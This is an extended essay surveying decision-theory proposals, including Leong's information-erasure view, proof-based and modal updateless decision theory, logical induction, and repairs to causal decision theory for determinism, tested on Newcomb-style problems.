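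Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the agent would take only that box if she saw it full. If she sees the million, she can infer that she will one-box, so there is no consistent world in which she sees it and two-boxes. Leong has her erase all information about her choice, including the fact that the box is full. This leaves two consistent possibilities. Either she sees a full box, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, or she sees an empty box, two-boxes and gets $1,000, so one-boxing is better. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker can reason the same way once she erases the fact that she is in town.

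The predictor has to know how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, but no two-boxer ever sees one. Leong proposes that the predictor simulates the two-boxer's response to an input that represents this impossible situation.

The agent can also erase too much. Suppose she will get to choose between $1,000 and $2,000 after one-boxing, or between nothing and $10 million after two-boxing. If she erases everything about how she makes decisions, she no longer knows that she would take the larger amount, so the value of two-boxing could be either $1,000 or $10,001,000. Leong suggests that she instead choose a single policy for all three decisions. The best policy is then to two-box and take the $10 million.

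Leong's view also implies that whether two people's choices are linked can depend on what each of them knows. Suppose that two people must each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will match their choice. The predictor tells the first person that the second will choose A, so the first should treat the second's choice as fixed. It tells the second person that the first will match their choice, so the second should treat the first's choice as changing with their own. Only the second person should think that their choices are linked. So Leong would not be troubled if, as MacAskill claims, the physical world contains no fact about which systems are linked to the agent.

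But people rarely have such information about each other, and Leong doesn't explain how they should decide without it. The proposal takes the linked processes from a causal model and leaves the required similarities between f and f′ "as of yet unstated". This is enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma. After the agent erases what she knows about her choice, only two possibilities are consistent, because the twins either both cooperate or both defect. If she is playing against her brother, there are four, because he may or may not choose as she does, and she has to decide how likely each possibility is. If she uses ordinary conditional probabilities, her theory is updateless EDT again, and she will one-box for a predictor who only checks her genes.

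## Formal agents whose counterfactuals are fully defined

Hebbar and Leong both rely on someone to judge what would change along with the agent's output. Researchers at and around MIRI have designed agents whose worlds consist entirely of code. Such an agent reads the code and proves theorems about what follows from each of its possible outputs. These agents are the strongest constructive reply to the underspecification objection because they make definite choices, which one can sometimes work out by hand.

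The designs belong to updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's forerunner of FDT. Like FDT, UDT has an agent suppose that its algorithm has a different output. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) judged that graph-based UDT would be underspecified until somebody explained how to draw the graphs. Proof-based UDT doesn't need a graph.

### An agent that searches for proofs

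Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a short program. A() returns the agent's choice, 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and U() returns the amount the agent wins.

```
U():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 1000000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    return box_B if A() = 1, otherwise box_A + box_B
```

The program runs the agent's code once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. The agent can read the code of U and its own code. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

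```
A():
    for each act a:
        search for a proof of "A() = a → U() = u", for some number u
        write down the first u found
    return the act with the highest u
```

The arrow is the logician's "if ... then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false.

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent supposes that A() = 1. The code then puts $1,000,000 in box B and returns the contents of box B, so the agent can prove "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000". If A() = 2, box B is empty and the code returns $1,000, so it can also prove "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". If these are the proofs it finds, it one-boxes.

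The agent reached this result without anyone specifying where the predictor was or drawing an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction. It would reach the same result if the predictor ran a differently written copy of A, as long as the agent could prove that the two versions always give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein claim that some proof will show where the agent's algorithm is in the world and what follows from its output, however the world contains it.

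The same procedure also recommends smoking when the smoking lesion problem is written as a simple program. If the program determines, without running A, whether the agent gets cancer, the agent can prove that smoking leaves it $1,000 better off. So the agent reaches both verdicts that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, without a hand-drawn graph.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent of this kind can fail at a much easier task. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it keeps the one it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

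Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. Then the agent will find it, compare 5 with 0, and take the $5.
2. In that case A() = 5 and U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() is not 10, so the second half is also true, because an arrow sentence with a false first part is true.
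4. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.

The four steps above show only that if P is provable, then P is true. But according to Löb's theorem, if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional, it can also prove P. The system can carry out the four steps, so it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove this for every sentence. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction. That statement then amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove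 a contradiction.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof "spurious". The proof is valid, but it establishes only that the agent would not take the $10, not what taking it would lead to. This is another form of the problem of vacuous counterpossibles.

The same failure can occur without the built-in preference for the $10, which makes the agent take the $5 only in response to a proof. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives it for an agent that evaluates both acts and knows that it would find a spurious proof about the $10 before the sensible one. An agent that doesn't know its search order can't infer from the existence of a proof that it will find that proof first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent with an honest proof checker but a malicious proof searcher. The searcher feeds it a valid but spurious proof, and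 the agent acts on it.

Checking short proofs first helps when the world is as simple as this one. But if the world's code is hard to analyse, the shortest proof may be a spurious one that doesn't require that analysis. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested ignoring a conditional if there is a shorter proof that its first part is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

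### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed the usual repair, which consists of one extra instruction at the start of A:

```
if there is a proof of "A() ≠ a" for some act a, return a
```

An agent with this rule takes any action it can prove it won't take. If its formal system proves only truths, it can never find such a proof, because the agent would then make the conclusion false. Slepnev uses this to show that the agent one-boxes. Suppose the agent could prove a conditional with the wrong payoff, such as "A() = 1 → U() = 42". It can also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000", and U() cannot equal both, so it could prove that A() ≠ 1. The rule would then make it return 1, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the agent can prove only the correct payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

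This version needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a sentence has a proof of any length, so no computer could run it. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. They use a variant that first looks for a proof that some act leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that the act would lead to the best outcome. It would therefore take that act, unless it had already found another act that provably leads to the best outcome. The variant thus gets the benefit of Nesov's rule without a separate instruction.

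Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of proof-searching agents, some form of this trick is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available act. But he isn't satisfied with it, because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge and it isn't clear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the choice as a dilemma. An agent that acts in accordance with proofs about itself is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and an agent that defies them runs into "troll bridge" problems.

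In a troll bridge problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses while the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing ends badly. An agent that defies proofs about its own actions would then cross only if it also proved that it wouldn't, and crossing after such a proof would make its system inconsistent. The troll would then destroy the bridge, so crossing would end badly. Because the agent can prove that this follows from the supposition, Löb's theorem lets it prove outright that crossing ends badly. It therefore doesn't cross, even though its system is consistent and the bridge is safe.

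The procedure also gives bad results when used to judge other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", which is worth 1, when it could have output "Medium" for 2 or "High" for 3. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", one can prove that if it outputs "Medium", it gets 3. The procedure may then identify "Medium" as the program's best option. So the repair protects an agent that runs the procedure on itself, but it doesn't provide a general account of what would have happened if an algorithm had given another output. FDT would need such an account to serve as a criterion for other people's choices.

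### Modal updateless decision theory

Another version uses provability logic, a modal logic in which "necessarily" means "provably", and doesn't need an oracle to work out what the agent does. A sentence is possible in this logic if it can't be proved false. An agent that one-boxes can therefore treat two-boxing as possible, provided that its formal system can't prove that it won't two-box.

The agent, which goes by the name of modal UDT, follows these instructions:

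```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each act a, in order:
        if "A = a → U = u" is provable, take a
if nothing has worked, take the default act
```

This description is circular, since the agent's act depends on what is provable about its act. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic removes the circularity. If a sentence is equivalent to a formula that contains it only inside claims about provability, it is also equivalent to a formula that doesn't contain it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes how to apply this to agents by writing the agent as a program that queries an oracle about what is provable, reading the circular formula off the code, and finding an equivalent formula that isn't circular.

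One can calculate the agent's act level by level. At level 0, every sentence counts as provable. At each later level, a sentence counts as provable if it is true at all the earlier levels, so the agent's act at each level depends only on the levels before it. Eventually the act stops changing, and this final act is the one the agent takes.

The table gives the result for two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the predictor runs the agent's code. In the other, the predictor fills box B if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will one-box. The agent considers all four payoffs, from $1,001,000 down to $0, and tries one-boxing before two-boxing.

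| Level | Predictor runs the code | Predictor relies on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,001,000 |
| 2 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | One-boxes, gets nothing |
| 4 and above | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | Takes the default act, box B is empty |

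When the predictor runs the code, the agent at level 0 first tests "if I one-box, I get $1,001,000". This counts as provable, so the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. At level 1, that sentence no longer counts as provable, because it was false at level 0. But "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" was true at level 0, since the agent didn't two-box there, so the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. By level 2, each of those sentences has been false at an earlier level. The next one, "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000", was true at both earlier levels, and it stays true from then on.

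So the agent one-boxes, and anyone who accepts the instructions and the program must agree. The level at which it two-boxes shows that Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent one-boxes, even though this is true. The agent can therefore consider two-boxing without contradicting anything it can prove.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a more general result. For a suitable class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does, modal UDT gets the best available outcome if its formal system includes a strong enough axiom about consistency. It does not need separate axioms for each problem.

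Provability logic can also define cooperation between different programs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, each would find a proof that both cooperate if there were one, and would then cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Versions of FairBot that check only proofs up to a fixed length also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* contrasts FairBot with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. FairBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently, which reduces the need to decide which programs are copies of which. But FairBot follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare the consequences of its options, so it is not itself a decision theory.

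### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the right-hand column of the table, modal UDT finds no useful proof and falls back on its default. It takes the default only if its search fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search fails, because it can't prove its own consistency. So even if the default is to one-box, the predictor finds no proof that the agent one-boxes, and leaves box B empty. The agent gets nothing if its default is to one-box and $1,000 if it is to two-box.

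A related failure is more damaging for FDT's supporters. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has limited computing time and fills box B if and only if he finds a fairly short proof that the agent will one-box. The agent has far more time, so it can run the predictor's whole search and find out what is in the box.

Suppose the predictor has filled box B. A proof-based agent that looks for the best outcome first can confirm this by running the predictor's search, so it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. But the predictor filled the box only because he had proved that the agent would one-box, so he must have proved a falsehood. If his methods are sound, the box must therefore be empty. The agent can confirm that too, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A trivial program that always outputs "one-box" would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily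 prove what it will do.

The agent does worse because it is better at predicting. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which the same thing happens. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows only that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees that he writes 9, and writes 1.

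In the discussion under Slepnev's post, one participant admitted to having "no good story" for problems like Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent's procedure is fully specified in these cases, so someone who wants it to one-box has to argue that the procedure is wrong rather than underspecified.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

Proof-based agents also need a proof for every act they evaluate, and Slepnev's agent fails if it can't find one. Real agents rarely have proofs about their payoffs, so it would be better if they could use probabilities. An ordinary probability function doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that knew its own code and inputs would have to be certain of its own output.

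*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the logical inductors that Hebbar would rewind to a step before the agent knew its own output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains them by comparison with a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If shares in "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" cost 10 cents, the probability assigned to that sentence is 0.1. An algorithm that sets these prices is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. A logical inductor therefore learns many patterns among mathematical facts long before it can check the individual cases.

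In his reply to MacAskill, Demski claimed that logical induction goes a long way towards answering Schwarz's charge of incoherence. It lets an agent know the axioms of arithmetic and still assign a sensible probability between 0 and 1 to each possible output of her algorithm. But he conceded that researchers had so far managed to use logical induction to define only an evidential sort of conditional, which is closer to EDT than to FDT.

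The agent also still has to evaluate acts that she expects not to take. If the probability of an act is exactly 0, its conditional expected utility is 0/0, which is undefined. If the probability is very small, the expected utility exists but may be absurd. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that the market prices "I take the $10 and get $10" at 0.0001 and "I take the $10 and get nothing" at 0.0009. The probability of taking the $10 is then 0.001, and the expected payoff from taking it is

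(0.0001 × $10 + 0.0009 × $0) / 0.001 = $1.

So she takes the $5. Traders can make a little money by selling the second sentence, since it never comes true, but the first sentence never comes true either. Both prices may fall towards zero, and nothing guarantees that their ratio becomes sensible.

An agent's doubts about its own hardware don't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. So if it went right, it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The conditional probabilities may be accurate, but if they are why the agent always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

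They also consider making the agent occasionally choose each act at random. This forces it to gather evidence about every option, and it often works. But an act can have different consequences when the agent performs it unpredictably. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but she wouldn't get the job if she had a settled disposition to steal.

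The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows what the agent normally does but can't foresee its random choices. An agent that normally one-boxes will find $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it two-boxes. If it normally two-boxes, it will find box B empty when it randomly one-boxes. Either way, its random choices suggest that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists recommend this comparison, but an FDT agent is supposed to reject it.

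### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

A more recent proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of probability functions instead of just one, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Its model of the world can also depend on its policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem and others.

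In their version, box A holds $1, and box B holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor has accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfection, and expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The agent's expected payoff is therefore

10 × [(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

This increases with p if α is above 0.55, so the agent should one-box against any predictor more accurate than that. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing is worth $2. In the simulations, the agent chose the optimal policy at every accuracy Aryal and colleagues tested.

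They conclude that it one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an EDT agent. But they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula that links the prediction to p, and they acknowledge that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Considering the worst case also seems to add nothing to the calculation, since everything is known. The formula serves the same purpose as the arrow in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, so the experiment doesn't help with a predictor who checks only the agent's genes or nationality, where the dispute is about which formula to use.

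### What a precise relative can show

Demski wrote in 2019 that toy models such as modal UDT "lend credence to the idea that there's something there" in FDT. He granted that calling them examples of FDT is "a bit awkward", because FDT is supposed to use graphs of functions and modal UDT does not. Leong is less hesitant and uses the term "proof-based FDT".

These agents are counterexamples to the claim that a deterministic agent cannot coherently compare the outputs of its own algorithm, since Modal UDT does so and one can calculate the result. They also weaken the claim that nothing could determine which other systems would change along with the agent's output, because the agent's proofs determine this in a world made of code.

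However, an agent in the physical world would need a complete formal description of that world, including the function that the agent itself computes. This brings back Hanson's question about where the program ends and the data begin. The agent also can't derive a proof from a statistical link between choices and predictions. If it had a full description of a predictor who checks only nationality, it could prove what he put in the box without considering its own choice, so it would two-box. For the same reason, it would defect against a brother whose code it could run from start to finish, however similar his reasoning was.

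A system therefore depends on a proof-based agent's choice, roughly, if the agent can't work out what the system does without settling its own choice. This criterion is precise, but it makes dependence vary with the agent's ability to prove things. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is right about the agent because he has reasoned about its code. If proof-based UDT were the correct way to complete FDT, FDT's supporters would have to give up one-boxing against such a predictor whenever the agent can out-compute him.

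Demski would rather treat such failures as requirements for a future theory of logical counterfactuals. That is a sensible research plan, but it means that no existing theory is the missing one. The precise theories also disagree with each other. An agent that learns from random experiments two-boxes where modal UDT one-boxes, and FDT as stated doesn't determine which of them, if either, has the right counterfactuals. The people who built these models also seem to have thought that they didn't supply the missing theory. Soares published the proof-based algorithm with Fallenstein two years before he and Levinstein conceded that FDT was incomplete.

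## What causal decision theory leaves open

Causal decision theorists also have to say what would have happened if an agent had done something she didn't do. They have several accounts of what an act would bring about, and these accounts agree in most cases but not all.

### Four versions of CDT

Gibbard and Harper's version uses ordinary counterfactual conditionals. Write A □→ O for "if the agent were to do A, outcome O would result". The utility of each outcome gets as much weight as the agent gives to that conditional:

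U(A) = Σₒ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

On the standard theory, the truth of this conditional depends on which possible worlds are closest, so the formula needs an account of closeness. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the usual account, which comes from Lewis. The closest worlds match the actual world until shortly before the act, then diverge just enough for the agent to act differently. If the laws of nature are deterministic, this divergence requires a small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis called a miracle. After that, the closest worlds follow the actual laws again.

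Lewis's version of CDT divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, which are maximally specific propositions about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives two for Newcomb's problem. On the first, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing would yield $1,000. On the second, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies its value on each hypothesis by her probability for that hypothesis and adds up the results.

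Joyce uses imaging, which moves each world's probability to the nearest worlds where the supposition holds. If box B is full in a world where the agent two-boxes, it is still full in the nearest world where she one-boxes.

Pearl's interventions keep the past fixed in much the same way. *Causal decision theories*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of changing Lee Harvey Oswald's decision to shoot Kennedy without changing anything that came before it.

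If an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks that box B is equally likely to be full or empty, all four versions keep that probability at one half whichever option she supposes she takes, so the expected value is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. According to Kment, Lewis's and Joyce's versions agree with Gibbard and Harper's whenever the agent is certain that each option has some definite outcome, even if she doesn't know what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares choose Pearl's version because it is easy to formalize, and say that any other version that treats the prediction as causally independent of the act will give the same verdict.

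These four versions of causal decision theory all need more than the agent's probabilities. Gibbard and Harper's version and Joyce's need a ranking of possible worlds by closeness, Lewis's needs hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and Pearl's needs a causal graph.

### Where the versions part

Gibbard and Harper's formula can fail to assign a value to an act when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent could pay $1 for the toss of an indeterministic coin that wins her $10 on heads, and she declines. If she had paid, the coin might have landed either way, so it is neither true that she would have won nor true that she would have lost. The formula therefore assigns the toss no value. Lewis lets a dependency hypothesis specify the chance of each outcome, which makes the toss worth 0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $1 = $4. Joyce's imaging can also handle the case by dividing a world's probability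 among several nearest worlds.

A lottery case that Kment adapts from Dorothy Edgington shows a difficulty with closeness. An agent declines to buy ticket 17, which then wins an indeterministic draw. It seems true that she would have won if she had bought it, so the closest worlds where she buys it must match ours in the result of the draw, even though the draw takes place after her choice. But if the lottery company had used a different machine of the same design, ticket 17 might well have lost. Kment's explanation is that we keep the result fixed when we imagine her buying the ticket because we believe her purchase doesn't influence the draw, and we let it vary when we imagine a different machine because we believe the choice of machine does. If this is right, we have to know what causes what before we can tell which worlds are closest.

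Kment also describes a case in which causing a good result differs from making a difference to whether it happens. If anyone presses either of two buttons, a Department of World Improvement will improve the world the next morning. The agent can press her button before 8 p.m., and she is certain that Mary will press the other one shortly afterwards. If the agent presses, she causes the improvement. If she doesn't, Mary causes it. A theory based on causing good results would recommend pressing, but the versions of CDT above treat the options as equally good, because the world improves either way. This seems right, assuming she doesn't care who gets the credit. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* concludes that, because causes and counterfactuals differ, a theory based on counterfactuals is a superior rival to CDT and not a version of it. It adds that the two also differ when an act constitutes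 a good outcome instead of causing it, and when determinism is true.

### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed has used determinism to construct what look like counterexamples to CDT. An agent must either raise her arm or keep it down, and either act counts as a bet on a proposition P. P says that the state of the universe yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she keeps her arm down. Kment gives the payoffs as follows:

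| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Keep arm down** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The agent is certain of determinism, so she knows that if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. It seems obvious that she should keep it down. The argument doesn't assume that determinism takes away her freedom. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a similar bet and stipulates that the agent is free to take either side, even though past events already determine her choice.

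CDT recommends raising her arm. P is about yesterday and the laws, which her act doesn't affect, so CDT uses the same probability p for both options:

- Raising her arm: $10p − $1(1 − p) = $11p − $1
- Keeping it down: $1p − $10(1 − p) = $11p − $10

Raising her arm comes out $9 better whatever p is. But the calculation gives weight to winning $10, which she is certain won't happen.

One could blame the usual account of closeness instead of CDT, but replacing that account solves only the original version of the bet. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if the laws are deterministic and the agent had chosen differently, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Lewis's account keeps the past and violates the laws. Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws and let the past vary. On their view, yesterday's state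 of the universe would have been slightly different if she had acted differently, and P would have changed with it, so CDT gives the right answer. But Kment shows that rewording the bet brings the problem back. If P is about what yesterday's *actual* state determines under whatever laws there are, then keeping the laws keeps P fixed, and CDT again recommends raising her arm.

Ahmed's other case is about asserting a scientific theory. Let L be a deterministic theory of physics, and suppose that an agent must either assert L or deny it and gets $1 for speaking truly. On Lewis's account of closeness:

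1. Suppose that if she asserted L, she would speak truly. Then L and yesterday's state together determine that she asserts it.
2. In the nearest world where she denies L, yesterday's state is the same. If L were true there, she would assert it. So L is false there, and her denial is true.
3. Therefore, whenever asserting L would earn her the dollar, denying it would too.

CDT therefore never recommends asserting L over denying it, however confident the agent is that L is true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) write in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that CDT as it stands tells people to deny Newtonian physics. They blame the standard test for counterfactuals and think CDT can survive the case.

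### Repairing CDT for determinism

Sandgren and Williamson's earlier paper responds to the bet on the past. They describe Simone, who is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. Under CDT, the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, so CDT recommends taking it, although she can only lose.

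They agree with Simone that she would win the car if she bet and H were true, but they think this is irrelevant to her decision. Under their Selective Causal Decision Theory, she gives no weight to an outcome she knows would require a violation of the laws. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes and otherwise calculates as CDT does. Betting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. In Ahmed's bet, raising her arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

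In most decisions, someone who believes in determinism knows that some of the outcomes she is considering would violate the laws of nature, but she doesn't know which, so she excludes nothing and follows CDT. Sandgren and Williamson therefore expect their theory to recommend two-boxing. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. One version that looks difficult is where the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. She would have to exclude both outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson also decline to say whether she should exclude outcomes that an oracle or a time traveller has told her won't happen.

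Kment's repair is more thorough. Kment thinks that an agent evaluating an option should hold fixed every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and assume that the option is compatible with all of them. If she is certain of determinism, raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if they determine that she raises it. In that case P is false, so raising her arm is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, keeping it down is worth $1.

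Kment objects to Selective CDT with a variant of Ahmed's bet. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. The agent wins $1 by raising her arm if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and by keeping it down if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without violating any law, so Selective CDT excludes nothing and recommends raising her arm, which seems to have more ways to win. But if she raises it, P is false and she wins only on heads, which has probability 0.4. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins on tails, which has probability 0.6. Kment's theory gives these values, so it recommends keeping her arm down.

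Joyce defends CDT's original verdict. In a similar case where the agent is only highly confident of a deterministic law, he argues that if the law holds, she has only one option and so no real choice. She should therefore deliberate as though the law were false, and raise her arm. Kment replies that the past might determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it. Joyce's reasoning also has an unwelcome result if it extends to bets on determinism itself. Suppose an agent is nearly certain of determinism and must choose between two bets. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it pays $1 if it is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. If she deliberates as though determinism were false, she bets against it.

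Kment's theory also has a price, because it makes the choice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent thinks the past and the laws determine it. Suppose that she thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that they don't determine her choice, she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, as in CDT. If she is certain that they do, she values them at $990,000 and $11,000, as in EDT. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average. When the weight on determination is the same for both options, call it d, one-boxing has an advantage of

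$979,000d − $1,000(1 − d),

which is positive if d is above about 0.001. So a causal decision theorist who accepted Kment's repair, thought that there was a 1% chance that the past determined her choice, and considered herself equally likely to choose either way would have to one-box.

The values can also jump. Suppose the agent is first certain that the past fixes the chance of her act at 99%, then becomes certain that the chance is 99.9%, and then 99.99%. The values stay at $500,000 and $501,000. When she becomes certain that the past determines her act, they change suddenly to $990,000 and $11,000. This jump closely resembles the discontinuity that MacAskill found implausible in FDT. Kment replies that it is not surprising, because her probability that the box is full, given that an option is compatible with the past and the laws, changes just as suddenly.

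These disputes show that "choose the act that would bring about the best expected results" doesn't settle every case, even for an agent who knows exactly what her act influences. But each side has a rule that gives a definite answer to Ahmed's bet, so they can argue about which is right. FDT's critics complain that FDT has no comparable rule for Newcomb's problem.

### Death in Damascus

CDT can also fail to give stable advice when nobody disputes the causal facts. In Death in Damascus, Death's appointment book is already written, and nothing the man does now can change it. Yudkowsky and Soares value his survival at $1,000,000 and put the cost of fleeing to Aleppo at $1,000. Let x be the man's probability that he will stay in Damascus. Death predicts people perfectly, so x is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, he uses the same x to evaluate both options:

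- Staying: $1,000,000(1 − x)
- Fleeing: $1,000,000x − $1,000

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he decides to flee. Suppose this makes him 90% sure that he will flee. Now staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing is worth $99,000, so he decides to stay.

Joyce proposed a procedure that ends this cycle. The man adjusts his beliefs until he is indifferent between the two cities, which happens when x is 0.5005. He then chooses using a pseudorandom source he can't predict, with a 50.05% chance of staying. Death can predict this choice too, so the man still dies, and about half the time he also wastes $1,000 on the journey.

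Yudkowsky and Soares think this still leaves CDT with a serious problem. At x = 0.5005, the man values each option at $499,500, as though he had about an even chance of surviving, but he is certain that he will die. Suppose someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin whose result even Death can't foresee. If he tosses the coin to pick his city, he really does have an even chance of survival. But half of $1,000,000, less half of the $1,000 for the journey, is also $499,500, so by his calculation the coin adds nothing and he won't pay $1 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz, responding to their use of a similar case of Ahmed's, says most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets that case wrong.

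Whoever is right about the coin, the man's difficulty differs from the one critics find in FDT. He has the causal graph and probabilities that CDT requires, but no rule for revising his beliefs about his own act while he deliberates, and CDT's basic formula doesn't contain one. Joyce's procedure fills this gap, at least for those who accept its results. FDT's advice to stay is stable only because FDT uses a different graph, in which Death's book depends on the man's decision function.

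### Does CDT imagine the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares trace CDT's troubles to what they call "impossible interventions". They imagine a CDT agent who has two-boxed against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. He believes that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. In a passage Schwarz quotes from the manuscript, they say causal decision theorists ask us to imagine the agent's act changing while his decision function behaves as before. If his act just is the output of that function, this is impossible, and CDT relies on counterpossibles as much as FDT does.

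Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists don't ask for this. When they consider what would happen if someone took one box, they consider a scenario in which that person's decision function outputs one-boxing. He thinks that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's theories certainly evaluate ordinary options without appealing to impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's plausibly does so.

Schwarz seems to be right about this. There are possible worlds in which the agent runs a function that one-boxes, and others in which his function outputs "two-box" but a malfunction makes him take one box. The predictor may be wrong in either kind of world, because it is a contingent fact that he is always right. Yudkowsky and Soares can still object that an agent who is certain of the predictor's accuracy shouldn't base his choice on worlds where the predictor fails. This objection is to the worlds CDT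 treats as relevant, and it resembles Sandgren and Williamson's complaint about Simone.

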